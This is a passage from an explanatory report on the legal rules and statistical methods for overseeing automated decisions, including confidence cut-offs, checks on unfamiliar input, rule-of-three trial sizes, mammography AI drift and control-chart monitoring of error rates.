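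As in the SCHUFA judgment, the test is how much the output influences the decision, so a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees every case. An agency that had no impact assessment by 3 April 2026 had to complete the missing work, obtain a waiver or switch off the AI function. Having an official approve each decision was not enough to comply, although the same step might take a British organisation outside the rules on automated decisions.

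The deadline allowed exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding that it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Limited pilots are exempt. An agency official can also record a finding that a particular system is not high-impact, even if its type of use is presumed to be high-impact under the memorandum. Agencies must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and recertify it every year. They must also publish a summary of their waivers, or state publicly that they have none. The summaries can show which requirements an agency has waived, but not how well it carries out the others. The memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights.

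Its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Software like Australia's would therefore probably not be covered, even though it cancels payments. An organisation borrowing the approach should apply it to every system that makes important decisions, whatever the technology.

Under most rules, a system keeps running until someone shows that it is unlawful. Here the agency must show by a set date that it has done the required work, or the system stops. This default is worth adopting elsewhere. DEWR adopted a similar test in Australia only after its unlawful cancellations became known.

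### Rules that allow more automation

Britain, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. Until February 2026, its version of the GDPR generally prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with narrow exceptions like those in the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now generally permits them, provided that organisations tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

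The old kind of restriction still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. To fully automate a decision that relies even partly on such data, an organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. A British insurer might therefore be able to automate refusals of claims for cracked windscreens under the new permission, but it would have to meet these stricter conditions to do the same for hospital bills. Organisations also cannot fully automate decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for using personal data.

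A looser law is a reason to review a human approval step, but not enough reason to remove it. Suppose a lender introduced the step purely to comply with the old rules, and its underwriters have been overturning 5 of every 100 refusals the software recommends. If the lender removes the step, those five applicants will have to complain to get their refusals overturned, and some will not. Before removing it, the lender should find out how often its underwriters disagree with the software and who is right when they do.

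The new provisions also have no retroactive effect, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A lender that unlawfully automated refusals in 2025 still has to deal with those cases, even if it could lawfully automate the same decisions today.

### Does guidance justify a pull-back?

A document's name does not reliably show how binding it is. M-25-21 is labelled guidance, but federal agencies have to follow it. The ICO's guidance explains how the regulator interprets the law. A court may interpret the law differently, but ignoring the guidance carries some risk because the ICO investigates complaints and can issue fines. A bill or draft guidance imposes no duty yet, and its wording may change.

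The SCHUFA case shows how uncertain a regulator's reading can be. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority said in a press release that the Court's reasoning also applied to many AI systems (HmbBfDI, 2023). It thought that a computer's suggestion could count as a decision if it played a decisive role, for example when software sorts applications in advance. A lender that responded by giving every refusal to an underwriter would have paid for almost three years of extra work before section 37a took effect. During that time, the higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg were demanding more proof than the claimants could provide. In hindsight, lenders lost little by waiting, as PayTechLaw had found lawsuits only against SCHUFA, and none against lenders, by about two years after the judgment.

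It may have been worse for their applicants. If a score was wrong or missed something important, nobody at the lender was required to look at the rest of the file. As with DEWR's delay, the people affected bore the risk of waiting.

There are still good reasons to be cautious about guidance. Regulators can overstate what a law requires, and human reviewers are slow, expensive and can make mistakes too. Guidance can also arrive late. The ICO opened its consultation on the new British rules on 31 March 2026, almost eight weeks after they took effect. The Act also lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, overrule the regulator on a central point by making regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

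New guidance should therefore always prompt a review, but the organisation should reduce automation only if the guidance explains a duty that already binds the organisation and a qualified lawyer finds that interpretation credible. In that case, requiring a person to approve refusals is a reasonable precaution, as it would have been at DEWR. If the guidance only recommends good practice, the organisation can weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, as it would for any other improvement.

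A draft rule justifies preparation, such as counting the affected cases and estimating how many reviewers they would need. PYMNTS reports that bills in Louisiana and New Hampshire that emphasised physician oversight failed in 2026. An insurer that had only estimated its staffing needs would have lost a few days of work on each bill, but one that had already hired the physicians would have spent much more.

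### Dates that move

Even a law that has passed may not take effect when expected. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Under the amendment, the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

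Organisations had known for months that a postponement was likely, but the August date remained the law until the amendment took effect, less than a week before that date. A company that stopped preparing when the proposal first appeared risked being unprepared if legislators did not finish in time.

When a new rule loosens limits on automation, the danger is acting on it too early. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) reports that the British changes were delayed from 19 December 2025 to 5 February 2026, and Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* says they arrived "with minimal notice". A lender that removed its human approval step on the December date could have broken the old law for almost seven weeks.

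An organisation should therefore prepare for a new restriction by the date currently set in law, even if a later one is under discussion, and use a new permission only once the law granting it is in force. Months in advance, programmers can build and test a way to send refusals to a person for review, because the work will still be usable if the date changes. Managers can then turn it on when the date is certain.

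### A table linking decision rules to the law

None of this works unless the organisation knows which parts of its software depend on which law. It can record this in a table of the kind DEWR lacked. Each row links a decision rule to a legal provision and records the provision's exact wording, the autonomy level it allows, the date of the last check and the person responsible for the link (the owner).

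The table should include scores and inputs as well as final outcomes. SCHUFA's difficulties began with a score it did not regard as a decision, and section 37a bars particular inputs. It should also list the judgments and regulations that interpret each provision, because they can change the provision's effect without changing its wording.

When a provision changes, or a court or regulator reinterprets it, the organisation can follow these steps:

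1. The owner opens an impact check and records when the change takes effect, and whether that date is law or only proposed.
2. A lawyer and someone who knows the software follow a real case through the system together, which might have exposed the conflict at DEWR.
3. They write down who must now make the decision, whether the new wording leaves that person a choice, whether it covers delays and partial refusals, and whether it bars any of the inputs.
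4. They set the autonomy level for each affected outcome, and staff test the change before the start date.
5. If the check is unfinished on that date, a default action agreed in advance takes effect without another meeting.

The default response should depend on what the law changes. If a new law may require a person to make any refusal, the system can hold refusals for a reviewer and continue to approve claims. If a law bars an input, the organisation should stop using any score that may depend on it. If a law allows more automation, the default is to leave the system as it is. Stopping all automated decisions is rarely right, because claimants would have to wait for money they are owed.

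For the invented insurer, part of the table might look like this, assuming that it sells health cover in several American states:

| What the software does | Provision | What the law requires | Owner | Default if the check is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses care as medically unnecessary (California) | SB 1120 | A licensed professional decides | Medical director | Hold the refusal for a physician |
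| Refuses a claim as medically unnecessary (Arizona) | HB 2175 | The medical director reviews each denial individually | Medical director | Hold the refusal for the medical director |
| Pays for a cheaper service than the clinic billed (Indiana) | HB 1271 | A health professional reviews the change | Head of claims | Pay the billed amount and check it later |
| Refuses a claim because the policy has lapsed (all states) | Policy terms and state claims law | None of the three laws above requires a clinician | Head of policy records | Hold the refusal for a claims handler |

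The insurer could run a different process in each state, but it may find it simpler to give every decision of the first three kinds to a qualified person. Suppose that 60 of its 200 daily refusals rest on medical necessity, and that the software also downcodes 50 claims a day. Clinicians would then review 110 cases a day. At 12 minutes each, that is 22 hours of work, enough for about four full-time reviewers who each spend six hours a day on files. The other 140 refusals, for reasons such as lapsed policies and duplicate invoices, can stay automatic. A search of refusals alone would have missed the 50 downcoded claims, almost half of the clinicians' work.

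The table also helps with laws that have not yet taken effect. Suppose the insurer also decides requests for approval before treatment, and physicians in Utah already review every refusal. They see the software's recommendation before they open the patient's file. Utah will require independent medical judgment from 1 January 2027, and the insurer's lawyer is not sure whether this arrangement will qualify. The default could be to hide the recommendation until the physician has recorded a decision. The physicians would review the same number of cases, though each might take a little longer. The insurer could compare their decisions with the software's while the lawyer finishes the check.

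## How can a system recognise input it was not built for?

A business may redesign a form without telling anyone, unlike a legislature, which publishes its new laws. Suppose the invented insurer takes on a new broker that sends it 20 claims a day. In its claim lists, the broker puts the usual columns in a different order and writes the day before the month, but the insurer's software is designed for dates with the month first.

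One of the broker's customers has treatment on 4 September 2026, which the list gives as 04/09/2026. The software reads this as 9 April. The customer's policy began on 1 July, so the software rejects the claim because the treatment seems to predate the cover. On the next line, it reads the amount the patient has already paid as the amount the clinic charged, and pays too little. Both values look reasonable, so no error message appears. The weekly audit is unlikely to help, because it will include only about four of the broker's claims.

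In *Beyond Logprobs*, a study of software that extracts data from invoices, Kumar (2026) argues that a wrong value that triggers no warning is more dangerous than a missing one. Someone will usually notice a blank field, but to stop an error that triggers no warning, the insurer needs some other sign that the input is unfamiliar.

### Checks on structure and totals

The simplest defence is to compare each file with what it should contain. Software that checks the column headings against the expected list will stop at the broker's first file, provided the file has headings.

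Rules can also test the values that a system extracts. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Singapore bank OCBC developed for reading financial documents. It checks that dates and currencies exist, that amounts add up (net plus tax should equal the total), and that account numbers pass their checksums. An international bank account number, for example, includes two check digits. The software moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and divides by 97, and the remainder must be 1. One misread digit always changes the remainder. But if the software picks up the broker's account number instead of the clinic's, the number still passes because it belongs to a genuine account.

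A check on totals can miss errors in a similar way. If the software swaps a net amount of $100 and tax of $20, the total is still $120. A second rule, such as a maximum tax rate, would catch the swap.

Errors are harder to detect when a system reads day-first dates as month-first. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 221 have a day above 12 and are invalid with the month first. Another 12, such as 5 May, read the same either way. The remaining 132 become a different date without causing an error. Half of these move later in the year, so a rule against future treatment dates would catch most of them if claims arrive promptly. The other half move earlier and would pass this check, as when 4 September becomes 9 April.

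Checking the whole file is therefore better. If it contains one date such as 17/09/2026, the sender must be putting the day first. This works only if the software stops when a date is impossible in the order it expects. If it instead switches the order for that date alone and doesn't report the problem, it will read 17 September correctly but still read 4 September as 9 April.

Jin and colleagues found in tests that the rules added little. The wrong values were usually well formed, and the documents contained no numbers with checksums. The researchers expect the rules to be more useful on documents such as trade orders, which do contain such numbers. Rules are still worth having because they take almost no computation to run, but a file that passes them all may be wrong.

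### Comparison with known layouts

The OCBC system also compares each page with pages it has processed before. It divides the page into a 32-by-32 grid and marks every square that contains text. It uses the resulting pattern to find the 50 most similar layouts in its store, then works out where each field usually sits relative to a nearby label. A total in an unusual place gets a lower score, even if the software has read every digit correctly.

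When the store holds no similar past layouts, the scores fall and the system normally sends the values to a person. The number of similar layouts was the strongest single signal of whether a value was correct.

The fingerprint does not capture the content of the text. Swapping two columns of the same width could leave the pattern almost unchanged, and a different date order does not move anything on the page. A layout check would probably catch a redesigned invoice but could miss both of the new broker's peculiarities.

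Jin and colleagues add each new document to the store, so a new template stops looking new after a few occurrences, even if the software still misreads it. The insurer should give the software more autonomy with a layout only after people have checked how it reads that layout, however many similar pages are in the store.

### Statistical signs of unusual input

A page can have a familiar layout and still contain unusual values. Software can score how much each case differs from past ones and hold back any that score above a set limit. Suppose the insurer sets the limit so that 1% of ordinary claims exceed it. With 2,000 claims a day, staff will get about 20 false alarms. If the limit also catches 16 of the broker's 20 claims, staff will have about 36 files to check, and fewer than half will be the broker's.

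Comparing groups of cases can reveal a problem that no single case shows. The insurer normally refuses 10% of claims, so it should refuse about 10 of the broker's first 100, and will seldom refuse more than 16 by chance. If the software refuses 30, either the broker's customers are unusual or the software is misreading their claims. Those 20 extra refusals would be hard to notice in the company's weekly total of about 1,000 refusals, which can easily vary by 30 in either direction by chance. The insurer therefore has to count refusals separately by sender, layout or equipment, perhaps with a control chart (a graph with limits for normal variation) for each.

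This check can work within days because it does not require anyone to know which decisions were wrong. But an alarm does not prove that anything is wrong, as the new broker may just sell cheaper policies that cover less. The sensible response is to have people look at the claims rather than hold up every payment while someone investigates the statistics.

### Declining to decide

Software can also attach a confidence score to each case and pass the case to a person if the score is too low. Write $c(x)$ for the confidence score of case $x$ and $t$ for the cut-off. Two numbers describe the result:

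$$\text{coverage}(t) = P\big(c(X) \ge t\big)$$

$$\text{error rate}(t) = P\big(\text{wrong} \mid c(X) \ge t\big)$$

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides, and the error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong. The two figures should be quoted together, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends. A system that decides only the ten easiest cases in a thousand may have an error rate of zero, but people still have to decide the other 990.

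A government system in Bangladesh shows the trade-off. Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, trained a small model to read handwritten land registers and tested it on villages that were not in its training data. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each a probability. The system takes the lowest probability in any field as its confidence in the page. Scaled to 10,000 index pages, the results were:

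| Cut-off | Pages that pass | Wrong pages among them | Pages sent for full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | about 1,320 | 0 |
| 0.965 | 7,020 | about 91 | 2,980 |
| 0.99 | 5,280 | about 37 | 4,720 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.99 to 0.965 slightly reduces the share of passed pages that are right, from 99.3% to 98.7%. However, about 54 of the 1,740 additional pages are wrong, and this error rate of roughly 3% is the figure to weigh against the work saved.

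In practice, a person checks every page. For pages above the cut-off, a reviewer quickly confirms the values with one key. A second person approves every record. In the terms used for the insurer, the system stays at the approval level, and the confidence score affects only how closely people check each page.

The way a system calculates confidence also matters. A confidence score is usually judged by its AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For whole index pages, using the lowest token probability as the score gave an AUROC of 0.946. Using the probability of the first token gave only 0.525, because the model often misreads a later digit.

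Munim and colleagues found that 0.965 was the lowest cut-off that gave 99% accuracy in one group of villages, but accuracy fell slightly below 99% when they tested it in another group. Even with the stricter cut-off of 0.99, accuracy was below 99% in 5 of the 15 test villages. They advise starting each new village with a stricter cut-off and auditing the pages that pass. These villages were all in one district and used the same kinds of register, so a new broker's documents could differ much more.

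Jin and colleagues asked how many values a system could accept within a fixed error limit. They combined the layout and rule checks with image quality and the agreement of two different AI models. The table gives the share of values that this full system could accept. The last column gives the share when the system relied only on a single model's stated confidence. It shows a range because they tried two models.

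| Documents | At most 5% wrong | At most 10% wrong | At most 20% wrong | Stated confidence alone, at most 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% | 0.1–1.6% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% | 0.1–7.0% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% | 0.1–2.9% |

These limits apply to individual values. If each claim depends on ten values, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are unrelated, about 60% of claims will have all ten values right. An insurer that now gets 2% of its decisions wrong would need a much tighter limit, and would have to leave more of the work to people.

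The OCBC system sets its cut-off with a statistical method that guarantees, with a stated probability, that errors stay within the limit, whatever the distribution of the data. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as those used to set the cut-off. A new broker's claims come from a different source, so the guarantee is weakest for unfamiliar input, where it is most needed.

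### Results on layouts the software has not seen

Older software often depended heavily on the layouts in its training data. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, compare two language models with an earlier method that one of the researchers had helped test on the same collection of Spanish invoices. The earlier method's precision (the share of extracted values that are right) was 91.86% on layouts from its training data and 67.20% on a new one. After receiving three example invoices, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 95.24% on invoices with a clearly different structure, and Mistral-small reached 91.50%.

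This is a large improvement, although the new and old methods were tested on different unseen layouts. The invoices were also synthetic, so they lacked the stains, stamps and poor scan quality of real invoices. Without any examples, Gemini's precision was only about 81%.

About 4% of the fields had a precision below 50%, which the averages do not show. Both models made errors with the prices of energy and power, which some invoices give per day and others per year. Confusing the two could make a charge 365 times too large or too small. Mistral-small also tended to fill in fields that were not on the page.

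Newer models can still make many mistakes on unfamiliar material. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best commercial model that Munim and colleagues tested on the Bengali registers. With two worked examples, it scored 79% on the index pages and 81% on the full records. Their own much smaller model, trained on about 130,000 pages of such registers, scored 95% and 97%. Even a powerful general model therefore needs testing on the documents an organisation actually receives.

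Accuracy averaged over familiar and unfamiliar documents can mislead in the same way. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) recommends reporting accuracy separately for suppliers whose templates the system has not seen. The insurer should ask a vendor for the system's accuracy on a new client's first documents.

Methods for detecting errors can also perform worse on new material. Kumar combined 40 signals into a score, including the clarity of the scan and whether two differently worded requests to the same model gave the same value. On invoices, the score separated right values from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.928. When Kumar applied it without retraining to shop receipts, a type of document it had not seen, it was still useful, but its AUROC fell to 0.858.

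### How far to trust stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. This works with any model, including commercial ones that do not provide token probabilities, but the scores tend to be too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put questions from several tests to 11 models. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

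The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated a 34% chance of being right but were right just under 10% of the time. If an unfamiliar layout makes a document harder to read, stated confidence will be most inflated when the insurer needs a warning.

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate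 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but this example is weak because its score of 0.103 matched that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on material closer to an insurer's work. Each model answered 41 questions three times, drawing on a collection of invented finance and insurance documents. When GPT-5.6-sol was given only the relevant documents, it always stated a confidence of at least 90% but was right in 83% of cases, so any cut-off up to 90% would have accepted all its answers, including the wrong ones. Fable 5's highest confidence scores almost exactly matched its accuracy when it was given only the relevant documents, but were about five percentage points too high when it had to search the whole collection.

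The gap for GPT-5.6-sol is probably overstated, because the grading program rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers were given with a stated confidence of 80% or more. Provisionally correcting the grades lowered this to about 50%, which is still far too high for a system meant to decline doubtful cases.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrower task, identifying which answer a 17-year-old had written. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no useful indication of whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. That task has little to do with reading invoices, but stated confidence was also a weak signal in the tests on documents, with an AUROC of 0.692 in Kumar's study and between 0.55 and 0.74 in the one by Jin and colleagues.

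Asking the same model several times reveals answers that vary at random, but not errors that it repeats every time. Software that takes the month first, for example, will read 04/09/2026 as 9 April on every attempt, even if the writer meant 4 September. Checking with a different model works better, and it improved the results of Jin and colleagues. But Sánchez found that the six models tended to fail on the same questions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers.

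The insurer should therefore test any confidence score before relying on it, using several hundred of its own documents for which people have already worked out the right answers. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a cut-off that suited the old model may accept nearly all of the new model's answers.

### A rule for new clients

None of these defences would reliably catch every error in the new broker's files. The insurer can cover the gap by treating every new sender as unproven:

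1. All claims from a new sender start at the approval level. A person compares the software's reading with the document before any decision takes effect.
2. Staff count the claims they have checked, and record misread values separately from other mistakes.
3. After a set number of claims without a misread value, the insurer moves the sender's payments to sample checks. Refusals wait until enough of them have also been correct.
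4. If staff find a misread value, they look for the cause and correct it before starting a new count.
5. A change of layout returns the sender to the first step.

The count covers only misread values. The insurer's ordinary error rate is 2%, which includes disputes about how to apply a policy, so if every mistake counted, even a sender whose documents the software read perfectly would almost never complete a long run without one.

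### The rule of three

How many correct cases are enough? Suppose the software misreads a proportion $p$ of a sender's claims, and that each claim is independent of the others. The probability of finding no errors in $n$ claims is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is large, a long run without errors is very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

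$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 cases and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If the software misread 1% or more of the claims, it would get through 300 without an error at most about one time in twenty.

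| Claims checked, no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Working days at 20 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 3 |
| 150 | 2% | 8 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 |

Small samples prove little. Sánchez checked 25 answers that the grading program had marked as correct, and all 25 were correct. According to the study, up to about 13% of such marks could still be wrong (the rule of three gives 12%).

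The insurer has to apply the bound separately to refusals. The broker's first 300 claims will include about 30 refusals, and if all 30 are correct, they support an error rate of no more than 10%. At two refusals a day, it would take 150 working days, or about seven months, to reach 300 refusals. A person would have to check only two files a day during that time. These checks would make customers with valid claims less likely to lose money because of the order in which their broker writes the date.

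Good software can also fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 claims without an error. An insurer that can tolerate an occasional mistake could plan a longer trial, because 475 claims with no more than one error also support a rate below 1%. The insurer has to choose the longer trial before testing starts, because adding claims after an unwelcome result makes bad software more likely to pass.

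The same problem arises if staff just restart the count after every error. Software that misreads 1% of claims will eventually read 300 in a row correctly by luck, on average after about 1,900 claims. The rule therefore requires staff to find and correct the cause of an error before they restart the count.

### What breaks the rule of three

The calculation assumes that the trial cases resemble the later ones, which can be badly wrong, as the new broker's claims show. Suppose the first claims arrive on Monday 13 July 2026, each sent on the day of treatment. The insurer's software reads the month first and tries the other order only if the date is impossible. It therefore reads 13/07/2026 correctly, along with every later date in July, because there is no month above 12. By Friday 31 July, staff have checked 300 claims and found no misread dates, so the insurer moves the broker's payments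 to sample checks. On Monday 3 August, the software reads 03/08/2026 as 8 March, because that date is possible with the month first.

More claims from the same three weeks would not have helped. The trial has to include the variations that could cause trouble, such as dates early in the month, corrected invoices, foreign currencies and claims with several pages. If any of these do not turn up by chance, staff can make test documents that contain them.

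Similar cases cause a less obvious problem. If the 300 claims come from 15 clinics, with 20 from each, and every clinic bills in its own way, the trial has tested 15 billing styles many times over. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of claims per clinic and $\rho$ measures how closely errors within a clinic go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong). Even with a modest $\rho$ of 0.2, the 300 claims are worth about 62, and the upper bound rises from 1% to almost 5%. Munim and colleagues allow for this in their land records by treating whole villages as the unit when they calculate the uncertainty of their results.

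Reviewers can also miss errors. If they notice only half of the misread values, a run of 300 with no errors found supports an error rate below 2%, not 1%. Reviewers who see the software's answer first may tend to agree with it, so for at least part of the trial they should enter the values themselves before comparing. They will also make mistakes when doing this. In a small test on the Bengali registers, operators typing by hand got every value right on 56 of 60 index pages.

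Finally, the result holds only while nothing changes. If the broker updates its software in October, the 300 claims from July are evidence about a format it no longer uses. The insurer can tie its permission to a particular sender and layout, so that the broker's claims automatically go back to people when the layout is unrecognised. The insurer also needs to return claims to people when it updates its own software.

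### New machines in breast screening

Hospitals have met the same problem with X-ray images. In Britain's breast-screening programme, two people read each mammogram and recall the woman for more tests if they see signs of cancer. If they disagree, a panel may decide. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Google system that could replace the second reader. The system gives each case a score and recommends recall if the score is above a cut-off.

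On old mammograms from almost 116,000 women, the system found more cancers than the first human reader. But it would have recalled 10.9% of the women scanned on a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on an older Hologic model. The two groups were different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap. If it did, a clinic that replaced the older model with the newer one would have over 70% more women to follow up.

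Kelly and colleagues then ran the system silently on new mammograms at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services. Finding out which women had cancer would have taken years, so they monitored the recall rate instead. They wanted the system's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's, without adding too many cases for the panel. After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was well over the limit at both services, and the researchers raised the cut-off.

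| | System, before the change | First reader, before | System, after the change | First reader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The change brought the first service just within the two-point limit. The second remained more than five points above its human readers.

The system could still tell breasts with cancer from those without, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the main fault was the cut-off. The team had set the cut-off using images from around 2016. By the trial in 2023 and 2024, the services had newer machines and the human readers were recalling fewer healthy women. The researchers expect that a new cut-off can correct moderate shifts of this kind, but that larger changes in the images may require retraining.

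The system also rejects scans it cannot process: images that are too small, sets with missing or extra views, and scans of women with breast implants. Two human readers still read these cases. In a simulation based on the older images, the system rejected about 7% of cases and still cut the number of initial human readings by 46%. These checks are structural, like the insurer's test of column headings. The images from the newer machine passed because they were the right size and had the right four views.

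A new mammography machine can also make a system recall too few women. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the median score was 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips.

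The best single cut-off for all three makes of machine was 23. With it, the product flagged about 23% of the Siemens and GE images but only 5% of the Philips ones. It found about 90% of the known cancers on the Siemens and GE machines and 66% on the Philips. A manager who watched only for high recall rates would have thought the Philips site was doing best. A trigger based on recall rates therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

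Setting a separate cut-off for each make of machine reduced the share of images flagged overall from 18.6% to 12.7%. The best values were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. On the Philips machine, however, the product still found only 77% of the cancers, while the human readers had found 94%. That group included just 35 cancers, and the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same images on which they measured the results, which tends to make results look better than they would on new images. Blum and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to stop using such a product on some machines, which would reduce its autonomy for a defined group of cases. The product's licence covered all three makes, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference between them.

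Input can also change when an existing machine gets new software. In north-east Scotland, a software upgrade to existing Hologic machines roughly tripled the recall rate of another commercial AI product. The AI had not changed, and the human readers' recall rate barely moved. Researchers could trace the cause because the machines were upgraded on different dates and each jump in recalls followed an upgrade. They then needed separate cut-offs for the old and new machine software.

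The image files already included the software version. A rule that sent images from any unlisted combination of machine and software version to two human readers would have stopped the AI on the day of each upgrade, before anyone had counted recalls.

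## How large and how long must a decline in performance be?

Staff at the invented insurer audit 400 decisions a week and normally find 8 errors. Suppose one Friday they find 12. That isn't enough to establish that the true error rate has risen, because even at the usual 2%, a random sample of this size will contain 12 or more errors about one week in nine. Nor would a normal count rule out a rise, since at a true rate of 3% staff would still find 8 errors or fewer about one week in six. Managers will still be tempted to act at once, because a rise from 2% to 3% would mean 20 more wrong decisions every day.

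### The range of an ordinary week

A control chart marks the range of results that chance alone would normally produce. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, which recommends these charts to hospitals, distinguishes ordinary variation from variation with a special cause, such as a change in the data. An alarm means a special cause is likely, and someone then has to find it.

For counts of rare, independent errors, the limits are easy to work out. Such counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the average is $\lambda$ errors a week, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the customary limits as

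$$\lambda \pm 3\sqrt{\lambda}$$

With an average of 8 errors a week, the standard deviation is 2.8 and the upper limit is about 16.5, so the insurer's alarm sounds at 17 errors. The chance of reaching 17 in an ordinary week is about 0.37%, or about one false alarm every 270 weeks. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart cannot flag a week with suspiciously few errors, even though a count of zero may mean that auditors have stopped looking.

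This alarm is slow. If the error rate rises to 3%, the chance of finding 17 or more errors in any one week is only about 10%, so the alarm will take ten weeks on average to go off. By then the insurer will have made about 1,000 more wrong decisions than usual.

The false-alarm figure also depends on the estimate of the normal error rate. Ten weeks of audits contain about 80 errors, enough to estimate the rate only to within about 0.2 percentage points. If the true rate has always been 2.2%, false alarms will come about once in 110 weeks. The insurer should therefore collect a longer record before it sets the limit, and then keep its estimate of the normal rate fixed. If staff keep recalculating it from the latest few months, a slow decline in performance will raise the limit along with the error rate and may never set off the alarm.

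### Adding up the excess

American guidance for banks refers to "persistent deviations", and one way to define persistence is to require several bad weeks in a row. Suppose the insurer acts after three consecutive weeks with at least 12 errors. At a true error rate of 3%, the rule would take about 12 weeks on average to trigger, because a single week with fewer than 12 errors restarts the count. False alarms would be very rare (about one in 800 weeks), but the rule discards most of the information in the counts, treating 16 errors the same as 12 and 11 the same as none.

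A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps that information. Each week, staff take the running total, add the number of errors and subtract 10. If the result is negative, they set it to zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + X_t - 10)$$

Here $X_t$ is the number of errors in week $t$ and $S_t$ is the new total. The alarm sounds when the total goes above 8. In the run below, the true error rate rises from 2% to 3% after week 4.

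| Week | Errors found | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 10 = −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 + 12 − 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 + 7 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 0 + 13 − 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | 3 + 11 − 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 14 | 4 + 14 − 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 + 10 − 10 | 8 |
| 9 | 13 | 8 + 13 − 10 | 11 (alarm) |

No single week came near 17 errors, and week 3 looked as bad as some of the later ones. By the end of week 4, week 3 no longer affected the total. After that, the small excesses added up and triggered the alarm in the fifth week after the change.

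Staff subtract 10 because it is halfway between the 8 errors they normally expect and the 12 they would expect at a 3% rate. A more formal method gives nearly the same number. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgery, scores each case by how much more likely it is under the bad rate than under the good one. With rates of 3% and 2%, every error adds $\ln(0.03/0.02) \approx 0.405$ to the score, and every correct decision subtracts $\ln(0.98/0.97) \approx 0.010$. In a week of 400 audits, the additions and subtractions balance at 9.9 errors, so a higher count is evidence for the 3% rate over the 2% rate.

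The average run length is the average time until an alarm. It should be long while performance is stable and short once it has declined. The table compares the average run lengths of the two charts in weeks, using a normal approximation for the cumulative sum.

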